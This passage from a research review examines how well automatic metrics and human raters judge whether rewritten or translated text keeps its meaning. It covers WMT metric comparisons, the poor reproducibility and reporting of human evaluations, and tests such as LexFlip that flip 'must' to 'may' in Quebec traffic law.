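Metrics might be more dependable if they only had to identify very bad translations. Lavie and colleagues tested this on translations that one annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They set the best possible threshold for each metric, then compared the metrics with a second annotator using F1, which is high only if a metric or annotator finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms.

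For Egyptian Arabic, the second annotator reached 98% and the best programs 84%. The gap is wider than it looks, because Sentinel-src reached 76% without seeing any translations. Presumably so many translations were bad that flagging all of them worked quite well. People also did better than the programs for Serbian (86% against 74%) and Bhojpuri (78% against 67%). The best program beat the annotator for Icelandic, 54% to 46%, and neither did well for Russian.

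In the three languages where people did better than the programs, many of the bad translations were in the wrong language, dialect or script. A Serbian text can keep all its meaning in Latin instead of Cyrillic letters, so these results are as much about whether the system followed its instructions as about whether it preserved the content. The programs were also much worse than people at marking exactly where an error was, which anyone repairing a text needs to know.

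In 2026 WMT covered 21 language pairs and again treated human ratings as the gold standard. Its annotators used a new procedure, judging several translations of a passage together. The organisers' findings, cited in the translation-model paper *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, in *CompactQE*, likewise found that language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human rankings of systems more closely than traditional neural metrics did.

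Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe preparing for that year's new task of detecting error-free translations. They counted a translation as error-free if people had marked no errors and scored it at least 85. Their program, a prompted language model, scores each translation, so they also had to choose a cut-off for accepting one. The best cut-off on earlier data might not suit ratings from the new procedure. They therefore looked for a prompt whose results changed little when the cut-off moved, even if another prompt did slightly better at its best cut-off.

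The organisers score this task with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts. This single number reflects both faulty translations accepted and sound ones rejected, so a user who worries more about the first mistake would need the separate counts. This kind of metric can also take a lot of computation. Garland and Berger's program read about 68 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote nearly 11 million to score the official test data.

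### Ranking people alongside the metrics

Whether it is impressive for a metric to agree with human raters on 90% of comparisons depends on how often a second group of raters would agree with them. Proietti and colleagues measured this using seven translation test sets from 2020 to 2024 in which several people had rated the same output. For each test set, they treated one set of expert ratings as correct, then ranked the remaining human ratings and the metrics together by how well they matched it.

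The researchers treated ratings from MQM as the truth. In MQM, experienced annotators mark each error and classify its type and severity. No rater could contribute to both these ratings and a competing set, because people agree with themselves too easily. This restriction shrank the test sets, in one case to 145 passages.

The table compares the human ratings that came closest to the truth with a leading trained metric, which may be a different metric in each column. The figures for systems are soft pairwise accuracy.

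| Test set | Systems: people | Systems: metric | Translations: people | Translations: metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 96.5% | 86.8% | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 92.1% | 72.6% | 55.7% | 50.7% |
| 2022 English–German | 94.5% | 94.9% | 61.1% | 59.3% |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 87.2% | 87.7% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 English–German | 93.5% | 92.2% | 58.4% | 62.5% |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 95.5% | 91.2% | 52.9% | 54.6% |
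| 2024 English–Spanish | 80.1% | 86.1% | 63.8% | 69.2% |

In 2020, human raters did much better than automatic metrics. From 2022 the best metrics ranked translation systems about as well as human raters did, and from 2023 they were better at comparing single translations. This is the strongest evidence that a metric can substitute for a human rater, and the results held up when Proietti and colleagues used other human ratings as the ground truth.

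The comparison favours the metrics somewhat, because each metric figure is the best or nearly the best of many, while the human figure is the best of six at most. In 2024 the metrics were compared with only one group of annotators, who had followed a simpler procedure than MQM. The procedure makes a large difference. On the 2022 English–German set, raters who gave only an overall score, without marking errors, reached 66.6% for systems, far below both the metrics and the other human raters.

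Proietti and colleagues don't think their results establish that metrics judge translations as well as people do. One reason is that the measure for single translations appears to favour metrics that give finely graded scores, whereas people use a few round numbers. Some of the human ratings may also have been poor. In the small 2023 English–German set, most of the human evaluators ranked no higher than BLEU.

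A high ranking is also hard to interpret, because a metric might match the chosen ratings by judging translations well or by learning the raters' habits. One team of developers achieved exceptionally high agreement by training a metric to imitate the individual raters. A second human expert who has not learned those habits is at a disadvantage in such a comparison, even if their judgement is better.

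The most important objection for meaning preservation comes from the 2024 data. A version of Sentinel-cand, which reads only the translation and not its source, tied with the human annotators at ranking systems and beat them at comparing single translations. On that test set, one could apparently do as well as a person without checking the meaning. Proietti and colleagues suspect that the translations were so good that they differed mainly in small points of fluency. Matching people on such a test is weak evidence that a metric would detect "may" in place of "must". The harder texts WMT chose in 2025 partly answer this objection, since Sentinel-cand ranked systems poorly on them. However, the trained metrics that had looked so strong also did badly at that task.

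### Why most other tasks lack this evidence

Few tasks outside translation have enough human ratings for a comparable test. In the data that Gao and colleagues used, annotators had rated about 18,400 translations for English–German in 2022 (14 systems on 1,315 passages) and over 26,000 for Chinese–English. The legal study of simplified insurance texts had 297 passages, and the assessor at PAN graded three texts from each system.

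WMT can afford this because its organisers already collect ratings to decide which translation system is best, and researchers reuse them to test metrics at no extra cost. The campaign takes place every year, so developers can train a metric on past ratings and test it on new ones. Professional translators also already know how to compare two texts for meaning. Researchers in authorship obfuscation have no such supply of ratings.

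Human ratings are also scarce for translation outside the well-studied languages. In 2026 the WMT organisers dropped English–Korean from the comparison of metrics because they couldn't obtain human ratings for it. Garland and Berger had no rated translations into Northern Sámi, and neither speaks the language. They took 2,000 passages, assumed that half were free of errors, and damaged the other half with random punctuation mistakes, omissions and stray words. They acknowledge that this is nowhere near equivalent to real data. A program trained to detect random damage may miss the fluent, plausible mistakes that translation systems make.

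## The case against treating human ratings as a gold standard

When the WMT organisers test a metric, they count it as wrong wherever it disagrees with the human raters. That is fair only if the ratings are dependable. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) argues that a human evaluation, especially one used to test other methods, should at minimum support the same conclusions when repeated. It reports that most published human evaluations can't be repeated, and that the few repeats done by then had rarely ranked the systems in the same order as the original.

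Critics of human evaluation argue that most teams now design and document it too badly for it to be the standard for anything else. They don't generally prefer metrics. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, accepts that human evaluation is necessary because metrics can't be trusted, but objects that researchers treat it as a panacea. If the critics are right, a metric that correlates well with human ratings may only be matching the answers three or four people happened to give on one occasion.

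### One name for fifteen qualities

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, read 165 papers with human evaluations, published between 2000 and 2019 at INLG and its European predecessor. The papers contained 478 evaluations of some quality, under 204 names. The team grouped these by what people had apparently judged and found only 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" had 15 meanings, "readability" ten and "coherence" eight.

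Judgements of meaning had the same problem. Some researchers asked whether a text's content was correct given its input, which is close to asking whether a rewrite kept its meaning. They called this "accuracy", "correctness", "informativeness" or even "clarity", but other researchers used each of these names for something else. In some papers, for example, "accuracy" meant whether readers could tell which object a description referred to. To compare two accuracy scores, we therefore need to know what question the raters answered, but papers omitted the question for 311 of the 478 evaluations (65%). They also didn't define the quality being rated for 279 evaluations, and didn't name it for 98.

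The exact counts are uncertain, and another team might have counted 50 qualities or 90. In a late test of their classification scheme, nine of the researchers independently sorted the same ten papers, and their agreement on which quality each evaluation had measured was only 0.12 (Krippendorff's alpha). The five who agreed best reached 0.25. But Howcroft and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to missing information in the papers. This supports their main point, because if nine specialists can't work out what the raters judged, other readers are unlikely to do better.

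### What the papers leave out

Recent papers still omit many of the details that readers need to interpret or repeat a human evaluation. Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand for 20 such details. They would expect most studies to report 15 or 16. The median paper reported seven, only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20.

| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
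|---|---|
| Which qualities people rated | 98% |
| Number of texts | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Instructions to annotators | About half |
| Reasons for choosing these qualities | About half |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Any procedure to ensure careful ratings | 22% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |
| Power analysis (how many ratings the study needed) | None |

These rates are generous, because the team gave credit for even incomplete information. They also had a language model label the rest of the 1,891 papers that had passed their filters, but used its answers only as a supplement, and only for questions it had answered correctly more than 75% of the time. The human contributors made mistakes too. In a test on five papers, they matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Any percentage in the table could be off by several points,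 but errors of that size can't explain why the median was seven when the team expected 15.

*Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (2024) found that only 29.84% of recent papers with human evaluation had released their guidelines, and that 77.09% of those guidelines had weaknesses. About 7% of the papers had therefore released guidelines with no identified weaknesses.

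Checking for hallucinations, or invented content, is the part of this literature closest to judging meaning preservation. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. Most teams had people compare the output with its source. Seven papers used outside knowledge instead, and in 11 the standard was unclear. The two standards can conflict. If the original rule wrongly gives the driver ten days when the law allows fourteen, a rewrite that says "fourteen" is true but has not kept the meaning. One definition described a text free of hallucinations only as containing "no stuff that is not factual", which leaves the rater to choose between the standards.

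Guidelines were available for 46 of the 64 evaluations, but only six included examples. Just eight evaluations came with all ten details that Schmidtová and colleagues considered essential. They selected papers that mentioned hallucination and human evaluation especially often, so reporting is probably worse in papers that focus less on human evaluation.

Published agreement scores may also overstate how consistent human ratings are. In this survey, 27 evaluations came with no agreement score. Of the 37 with one, the researchers classed 20 as high, 15 as medium and only two as low. They suspect that teams leave out low scores because peer reviewers may hold them against the paper.

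### Repeating published evaluations

In the ReproHum project, many laboratories rerun published human evaluations. To find studies to repeat, Belz and colleagues searched two leading venues for papers from 2018 to 2022. They excluded papers with no new human evaluation of system outputs, and papers whose evaluations would cost over $2,000 to rerun or need rare experts such as doctors. Of the 116 papers left, about 5% contained enough public information for a rerun. After sending authors up to three emails each, the team had the basic details for 20 papers, or 17%.

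They then checked the 5% estimate on 20 more papers, chosen at random, and found the necessary material for one. One in 20 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 25%, so the check adds little precision, though both samples suggest that such papers are a small minority. The team could identify the dataset and language for all 26 experiments in the random sample. They could find out what instructions the participants had received in only three cases, and whether there had been a training session in only one.

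Complete information sometimes revealed worse problems, such as mistakes in the published report, faulty scripts, and researchers intervening by hand during an experiment. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) explains that, because of the difficulties, the laboratories would no longer reproduce the original studies as they stood, but would first standardise each design and then run it twice.

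Belz and colleagues also collected the results of six earlier repeats. The table shows the judgements most relevant to meaning, with simplicity for comparison. The spread is roughly the standard deviation of the old and new scores as a percentage of their average, so 0 means identical scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the systems came out in the same order in both studies.

| What people judged | Spread of scores | Rank correlation |
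|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 9.0 | 0.73 |
| Adequacy, minor errors | 17.8 | 0.50 |
| Semantic adequacy | 20.4 | 0.40 |
| Meaning preservation | 26.1 | −1 |
| Information coverage | 34.0 | 0.29 |
| Adequacy, major errors | 38.7 | 1 |

None of the repeats that ranked systems reproduced every ranking in the original study, although three individual rankings matched. The scores for major adequacy errors changed more than those in any other row, yet the systems stayed in the same order. Someone could rely on that result to choose the best system, but not to know how many errors it makes.

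The reversed ranking for meaning preservation is weaker evidence against human ratings than it looks. The correlation between the raw scores was exactly −1, but with only two systems, any reversal produces that value. If the two systems were equally good, their order would reverse half the time by chance. The repeat also used five raters and a ten-point scale, while the original used three raters and a five-point scale.

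Two ReproHum studies had opposite outcomes. In *ReproHum #0744-02*, Steen and Markert (2025) repeated a 2021 evaluation of whether programs that paraphrase questions preserve the questions' meaning. With extra material from the original authors, they found the results highly reproducible, but they warn that the annotators' task may have been much easier than in comparable studies. In *ReproHum #0669-08*, Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) repeated an evaluation of style transfer under conditions as close to the original as they could manage, and got significantly different results.

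Too few human evaluations have been repeated to estimate how often their results can be reproduced. Those that have been repeated are also unusual, because their authors kept their records and answered their emails. The studies that nobody can repeat may well be less reliable.

### How ratings go wrong

Some questions ask for more than one judgement at once. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 that combined two to four qualities, in the style of "how grammatical and readable is this text?" Suppose raters must give a single score for how clear and accurate a rewrite is, and they see Version A, which tells the driver that he "may" report the accident. Version A is clear but seriously inaccurate. One rater gives it 4 out of 5 for its clarity, another gives it 1 for its inaccuracy, and both have followed the instructions. Raters who are asked how "similar" two texts are must also decide for themselves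 what matters.

Asking annotators to rate each quality separately doesn't always produce independent ratings. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) points out that scores for different qualities often rise and fall together, which suggests that annotators have trouble telling them apart. A smooth sentence may then get a good mark for meaning because it reads well. But *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites an analysis in which ratings of summaries' language quality hardly correlated with ratings of how much of the source the summaries covered, although only well-written summaries covered a lot.

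Other raters make no effort, like more than half of the candidates for Thomson and Reiter's basketball study. Yet only 6% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read included any step to filter out careless answers. Careless raters can also agree with each other. Two raters in a hurry might both judge by how many words the texts share, and so accept Version A and reject Version B, the true paraphrase. Their agreement would be high even after correction for chance, though both were wrong about both texts.

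Small panels make the ratings noisy. If two individual raters correlate at r, the averages of two separate panels of k raters each should correlate at about

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

van der Lee and colleagues found that agreement in papers from 2018 was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. Agreement measures aren't quite the same as correlations, but they are close enough for a rough calculation. At 0.3, the averages of two three-person panels would correlate at only 0.56, and it would take ten people per panel to reach 0.8. At 0.10, the agreement among the law students who rated simplified insurance texts, it would take 36. The median study that Mei and colleagues read had three annotators.

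Using too few texts is a separate problem, because adding raters can't correct for an unlucky sample of texts. Suppose one program keeps the meaning in 90% of its rewrites and another in 85%, and flawless raters check 170 rewrites from each. The study has about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and the worse program will come out ahead about 8% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires nearly 700 rewrites from each program. None of the 284 papers reported this calculation, which is called a power analysis. Some repeats may therefore have failed because the original study was too small to rank the systems, rather than because of how people read.

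### Which repairs have evidence behind them

Reiter is a co-author of the study of non-repeatable experiments and one of the strongest advocates of human evaluation. In *Common flaws in NLP evaluation experiments*, Reiter (2024) blames these flaws on a research culture that puts too little emphasis on careful experiments. He thinks the culture can change, though slowly, and would start with how journals review papers. He also suspects that evaluations with metrics may be just as badly run, in which case the flaws in human studies are not a reason to switch to metrics.

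Reporting has improved in some respects. Of the 2018 papers with human evaluation, 12.5% gave an agreement score, compared with 46% in Mei and colleagues' sample from 2024 and 2025. The share giving the number of participants was 55% in the earlier sample and 77% in the later one. The two samples cover different tasks, but the increase in papers reporting agreement is large enough that it is probably real. But a third of the 2018 papers reported some statistical analysis, compared with 9% in the later sample, though Mei and colleagues may have counted more narrowly.

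Formal reporting rules have had limited effect. The main conferences use a checklist that asks for the full instructions given to participants, but when Schmidtová and colleagues looked at 47 papers from venues where it applied, 14 left the instructions out. INLG had no such requirement, yet seven of its eight evaluations included them. Better reporting doesn't make ratings reliable, but it helps other researchers discover when they aren't, as Onderková and colleagues did when they followed the original design closely and got a different answer.

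Asking people to mark errors instead of rating text looks more promising. In lecture slides, Reiter (2024) says he prefers this because he considers rating less objective and less reliable. The high agreement in the basketball study supports him, and the repeat studies collected by Belz and colleagues add weak evidence. Two of the four rankings based on marked errors came out the same the second time, compared with none of the seven based on scores on a scale. However, all four error-based rankings came from a single pair of studies and apparently involved only a few systems, which makes an exact match more likely.

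Translation provides stronger evidence. In Proietti and colleagues' comparison, raters who gave only an overall score matched the expert ranking of systems far less closely than other raters did. Part of that gap may exist because the experts produced their ranking by marking errors, which favours raters who use the same method. Even so, on six of the seven test sets, the best second group of raters matched the first at 87% or more. Experienced annotators who follow a detailed procedure can evidently rank translation systems consistently, so the failures elsewhere are not inherent in human judgement.

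Clear definitions seem to help most when the answer is a matter of fact. Howcroft and colleagues measured their own agreement before and after rewriting their guidelines. Agreement on the type of rating scale in a paper rose from 0.08 to 0.39, and on the paper's task from 0.17 to 0.50. Agreement on which quality the raters had judged fell from 0.20 to 0.12. They warn that the two rounds aren't strictly comparable, because the categories also changed. But better guidelines didn't obviously help them decide what a vague question measured, which takes interpretation, as does deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

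The evidence that training annotators helps is mixed. Mei and colleagues trained their contributors for three weeks but didn't measure how well they would have done without it. Wegmann and colleagues' trained annotators still agreed poorly on which interview replies were paraphrases. Expertise can also be a disadvantage. van der Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which experts caught problems that ordinary readers missed, but predicted ordinary readers' results only to a limited extent. A lawyer is the right judge of a contract that a court may have to interpret, but a panel of drivers would be better for a leaflet that tells drivers what to do after an accident.

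### When careful readers still disagree

Some disagreement between annotators remains whatever is done to reduce it. Wegmann and colleagues' trained annotators split 9 to 11 over whether the host's reply that the money can't hurt was a paraphrase. More training might push them towards one answer, but only by teaching them a convention, because the reply is ambiguous.

An average hides this kind of split. Suppose a program simplifies an insurance clause by replacing "automobile" with "vehicle". Five ordinary readers give it 5 out of 5 for meaning, and five lawyers, who know that a vehicle can be a bicycle, give it 1. The average is 3, the same as for a clumsy rewrite that all ten people rated 3. The clumsy text needs rewriting for everyone, but the simplified clause may be fine in a brochure and dangerous in a policy. About 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read explain how the team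 resolved disagreements. The most common methods were a majority vote (38%) and averaging (24%), and neither shows that there were two groups unless the team also publishes the individual ratings.

Mei and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell from a low agreement score whether raters read the text differently or were confused by the instructions. To find out, researchers can have the same people judge the same texts again some weeks later. If 20 people split 11 to 9 both times, with the same people on each side, their differing views of the text are stable. If many switch sides, they were probably guessing. The researchers can then make the question more specific, for instance by asking whether the driver would still break the rule by staying silent. If the two groups now agree, the original question was at fault.

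Schmidtová and colleagues therefore ask peer reviewers not to reject a study for low agreement if the team took proper precautions and discusses the result. van der Lee and colleagues also consider low agreement informative when the aim is to find problems in a text, but they warn against assuming that such ratings hold for readers in general. When a rule has been rewritten for publication, the minority view can matter more than the average. If three out of ten careful readers conclude that they no longer have to report an accident, some drivers will probably conclude the same, even though a majority vote would have approved the text.

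## Whether metrics notice small edits that change the meaning

Almost all readers would agree that changing "must" to "may" in "Drivers must report accidents" changes the meaning, even though careful readers sometimes disagree about meaning. Researchers can use edits like this to test metrics without first collecting ratings, because they know in advance which text is wrong. So far, metrics that measure similarity have done badly on such tests, and programs that check entailment have done much better. It is less clear how often the entailment programs also reject harmless rewrites.

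### Why the usual checks prove little

Developers often test a metric of meaning on easy pairs: a sentence paired with itself should get the highest score, and a sentence paired with an unrelated one should get the lowest. Beauchemin and colleagues required scores of at least 99% for identical pairs and at most 1% for unrelated ones, which they made by matching sentences from two Quebec motoring laws that shared little wording. Their metric, JUDGEBERT, failed both checks on every pair until they added such pairs to its training data, after which it passed both every time.

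Baral (2026) objects in *LEXFLIP* that these checks can't show whether a metric responds to wording or meaning, because the two change together. A program that only counts shared words gives identical sentences the highest score and unrelated ones a very low score. Unrelated legal sentences still share a few common words, so their raw scores would exceed the 1% limit, but setting all low scores to zero would fix that without adding any knowledge of the law.

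A more informative test changes a text's meaning but keeps nearly all of its words, so the number of shared words stays high even though the score should fall.

### One-word changes to the law

For this test, called LexFlip, Baral took French sentences from Quebec's Automobile Insurance Act and Highway Safety Code and made one small change to each. Many edits swap "must" (*doit*) and "may" (*peut*), as Version A does. Others swap the insurer with the insured, delete a negation, multiply an amount by ten, replace "all" with "some", or swap "before" with "after". A smaller group of edits, such as swapping "and" with "or", has a less clear-cut legal effect. A program removed edits that left a grammatical error, since the error, rather than the change in meaning, might affect a metric's score. In the remaining 373 pairs, the two sentences share an average of 93% of the words found in either,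 and never less than 75%.

Each metric scores the original sentence against itself, against the edited version and against an unrelated sentence from the same laws. The margin is the share of the metric's range, from identical to unrelated, that the edit uses up:

margin = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated)

A margin of 1 means the edited sentence scores as low as an unrelated one, and a margin of 0 means the edit doesn't change the score. Dividing by the range makes metrics comparable when their scores fall in different parts of the scale. For example, BERTScore with one French language model averaged 1.000 for identical pairs, 0.982 for edited pairs and 0.193 for unrelated pairs, so its margin is (1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193), or about 0.022.

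The table shows six of the 13 scorers. Its last column gives the share of sentences for which the edited version scored lower than the identical one.

| Scorer | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin | Edited scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 | 93.3% |
| Prompted judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 | 86.3% |
| Shared words | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 99.2% |
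| LaBSE (sentence vectors) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 | 100% |
| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 | 100% |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 | 11.3% |

The seven metrics that compare word or sentence vectors had margins between 0.022 and 0.039. Even a plain count of shared words did better. Two-way entailment was the only method that scored the edited sentences closer to the unrelated pairs than to the identical ones. The same program had margins of 0.42 and 0.47 when used in only one direction, which supports taking the lower of the two probabilities.

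The last column, where the vector metrics look perfect, is a weak test because any program whose score drops slightly with every change will do well on it. Someone checking a rewrite has to choose a threshold, and one strict enough to reject a text that scores 0.982 would probably also reject most real paraphrases, which change far more than one word.

The usual checks would have excluded the entailment program. Every sentence entails itself, yet the program gave sentences paired with themselves an average entailment probability of only 0.78, and just 1.3% of these pairs reached 0.99. This suggests that it also scores harmless rewrites too low. The edited sentences averaged 0.265, but the program could still have missed some of the edits. The average would be the same if two thirds of them scored near zero and the rest scored almost as high as identical pairs.

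Some edits were much harder to detect than others. Averaged over all 13 scorers, the margin was 0.33 for deleting a negation, 0.26 for multiplying an amount by ten, 0.24 for changing "must" to "may", and 0.07 for swapping "and" with "or". Swapping the insurer with the insured can reverse who has to pay, but it had the smallest margin, 0.035, based on only 14 sentences.

The prompted judge was the language model deepseek-chat, which rated each pair five times using a reconstruction of the scheme that Beauchemin and colleagues gave their law students. It did almost perfectly on the two usual checks, giving identical pairs 10 out of 10 and unrelated ones 1.06, but it gave the edited sentences an average of 6.69. This is partly because the scheme takes off one point per error, so a sentence with a single disastrous error can still score near the top. When Baral compared prompts using the same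 model, the margin rose from 0.42 with the students' scheme to 0.69 with a bare instruction, about the same as for two-way entailment.

The judge also gave an average score of 4.72 when "may" replaced "must" but 8.02 when "must" replaced "may", even though the second change also alters the meaning by turning an option into a duty. Baral concludes that the judge's scores follow how serious a change is, not whether the law is still the same. Such scores could be useful for deciding which errors to fix first.

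### What happens with harmless edits

A large margin is a good sign only if harmless edits lower the metric's score much less. Even a program that gave 0 to everything except exact copies would have a margin of 1, the best possible. Small margins are just as hard to interpret alone. A BERTScore drop of 0.022 of its range for changing "must" to "may" is a clear signal if changing "must" to "has to" lowers the score by 0.001, but not if that harmless change lowers it by 0.03. LexFlip contains no harmless edits, a gap that Baral acknowledges.

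Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how much this comparison can matter in *Compared to What?*, a study of language models' answers. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% of the time when they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first, which looks like bias on its own, is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. For a fair comparison, they recommend harmless edits that change about as many words as the edits under test.

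Another limit of LexFlip is that Baral decided by definition, without asking lawyers, which edits change the law. That is reasonable for most edits, but "may not" and "must not" both forbid something, so swapping "may" and "must" in a negated sentence might change very little. Swaps between "must" and "may" make up just over half of the set, so the overall margins largely reflect how metrics handle those two words. Entailment programs may also have done well partly because developers train them on many examples with negations, opposites and words like "all" and "some".

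An older test, in *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022), provides part of the missing comparison. Each metric scored two candidates against a reference sentence, a paraphrase in different words and a near-copy with one error. For a reference sentence about trade growing to over "$100 billion" a year, the paraphrase has "one hundred billion dollars" and the near-copy has "$814 billion". The metric is right if it scores the paraphrase higher, and guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results for content errors in English sentences, beside each metric's correlation with human ratings of single translations.

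| Metric | Paraphrase scored higher | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (two programs) | 92% | 0.44–0.45 |
| BLEURT | 80% | 0.71 |
| BERTScore | 61% | 0.62 |
| BLEU | 27% | 0.38 |

BLEU does worse than guessing because a near-copy with a changed meaning nearly always shares more words with the reference than a correct paraphrase does. BERTScore gave 0.982 to a sentence that called George W. Bush "she" and 0.980 to a correct paraphrase. BLEURT gave a higher score to a sentence in which the country Mali had become "Melissa" than to an accurate rewording. Most of the standard metrics were good at detecting omissions and additions but poor at detecting changes to names, numbers and pronouns.

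The entailment programs can't have succeeded by rejecting whatever differed from the reference, since the paraphrase usually differed more. The large margin in LexFlip is therefore less likely to come from strictness alone. But Chen and Eger tested only which of two sentences scored higher, so their result doesn't show that one threshold would accept most paraphrases and reject most errors. The entailment programs were also mostly at chance on fluency errors, such as spelling mistakes. That may partly explain their low correlation with translation ratings, because raters usually take fluency into account.

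The results depended heavily on the design of the test. Chen and Eger note that Karpinska and colleagues, also in 2022, found that the newer translation metrics were right more than 95% of the time. Karpinska's team compared each translation with a damaged copy of itself. The correct choice usually shared at least as many words with the reference as the damaged copy did, so a metric that only measures overlap can pass this kind of test.

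Developers can combine the two kinds of metric. When Chen and Eger mixed 20% entailment with 80% BERTScore, accuracy on their test rose by about a quarter and the correlation with translation ratings rose by about 4%. The same mixture with BLEURT improved accuracy but slightly lowered the correlation.

### When a metric rejects a text that is still right

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, looked for the opposite mistake, a low score for a text that is still correct. They took summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers, and had the language model GPT-4o rewrite each one in seven ways meant to preserve the facts. They compared six metrics' scores before and after rewriting. These metrics check a summary against its source document, so a rewrite that preserves the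 facts should score about the same as the original summary.

Some of the metrics wrongly gave lower scores to ordinary paraphrases. On the legal summaries, the average score from AlignScore, a metric trained partly on entailment data, fell from 0.52 to 0.38 after paraphrasing. An automatic check found contradictions in only 0.4% of the paraphrased sentences, so most of that drop was probably an error. Scores from two other metrics, MiniCheck and UniEval, hardly changed on the same paraphrases, which suggests that this kind of error is avoidable.

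Their scores did fall sharply on another kind of rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o add negations that kept the meaning the same, for example by changing "computationally expensive" to "not computationally inexpensive". On the legal summaries, MiniCheck fell from 0.84 to 0.40 and UniEval from 0.82 to 0.39. The researchers interpret this as a failure to handle logically equivalent negation.

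The metrics may have been right much of the time. The automatic check labelled between 54% and 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, and about 5% or less of every other kind of rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues reply that the check looks at one sentence at a time and may miss a meaning that the whole summary preserves. But in the example they print, the original says that certain programs learn from observations of fluid dynamics, the rewrite says that they do not, and no later sentence corrects this. They did not have people check the rewrites, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't be certain every edit kept the facts.

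A test with harmless edits therefore depends on human judgement too. Researchers can choose a harmful edit that is plainly wrong, but someone has to confirm that a harmless edit keeps the meaning, which is the judgement the metric was meant to automate.

### How a metric can match ratings and miss a reversal

A metric's correlation with human ratings mostly reflects the errors that are common in the rated texts. Suppose people rate 1,000 rewrites from 1 to 10. In 980 of them, the only errors are omissions, the ratings are spread evenly over the scale, and a metric gives every rewrite the same score as people do. The other 20 reverse the meaning, so people rate them 1, but the metric gives them all 10. The metric's correlation with the human ratings is still 0.91.

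For the FRJUDGE collection, Beauchemin and colleagues had GPT-4 simplify 297 insurance clauses and five law students rate the results. The students first decided whether each simplification was accurate, imprecise or plainly wrong, which set its maximum score at 10, 6 or 1 respectively. They then took off a point for each invention, omission, confusion of facts or inconsistent use of legal terms.

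The students gave the same score only 26% of the time. In Baral's reanalysis, three of the students averaged 7.6 and the other two 4.3, and for 63% of the clauses the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that legal expertise may have led the stricter pair to consider context and case law that GPT-4 did not have. The rating scheme probably widened the gap, because two students who find the same single error will give 9 or 5 depending on the score they started from.

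The ratings are more usable than the published alpha of 0.10 implies. That version of alpha ignores the size of a disagreement, and Baral got 0.325 with a version that accounts for it. Baral also estimates that the average rating from five such students would correlate at about 0.81 with the average from another five, so researchers would not need the panel of 36 that an alpha of 0.10 implies.

Baral correlated each student's ratings with the average of the other four to find out how well one person's ratings predict the rest. The table compares the result with those of several scorers and repeats the scorers' margins on LexFlip.

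| Predictor | Correlation with the students' average | Margin on LexFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 0.755 | 0.370 |
| Difference in length | 0.641 | 0.011 |
| One law student | 0.597 | Not tested |
| BERTScore (FlauBERT) | 0.482 | 0.035 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.395 | 0.670 |
| Shared words | 0.303 | 0.079 |

The difference in length between the original and the simplification predicted the ratings better than any of the untrained metrics of meaning, the best of which was BERTScore with the FlauBERT language model. It also did slightly better than the law students, but that comparison is uncertain because the length difference was evaluated on test sets of 89 clauses and the students on all 297. Length probably predicted the ratings well because omission was the most common error, each error lowered the rating by a point, and a simplification that leaves something out is usually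 shorter. Comparing lengths can therefore help detect omissions in these texts, but it can't detect "may" in place of "must".

JUDGEBERT had scored 0.74 when Beauchemin and colleagues tested it on clauses from the same set. That is less impressive beside the 0.64 for comparing lengths, and Baral does not report a margin for it. A metric trained on these ratings could learn to recognise little more than missing words.

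A metric can also correlate well with human judgments because the texts range from good to terrible. Zou, Tong and Li (2026), in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, deleted parts of BBC news articles and had a language model reconstruct them from what was left. Four annotators, three of them from the research team, judged 54 reconstructions without knowing how much text the model had been given. They checked whether three to five facts from each original had survived.

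When the model reconstructed the texts from half of their content, 52% of the facts remained intact. This fell to 21% with 30% of the text and 3% with a tenth. Yet the reconstructions from a tenth of the text still had a BERTScore of about 0.84, while their ROUGE-L score, which measures shared word sequences, fell to 0.14. The model had filled the gaps with fluent news prose, and Zou and colleagues found that prose in the right genre has a BERTScore above 0.8 "whatever it asserts".

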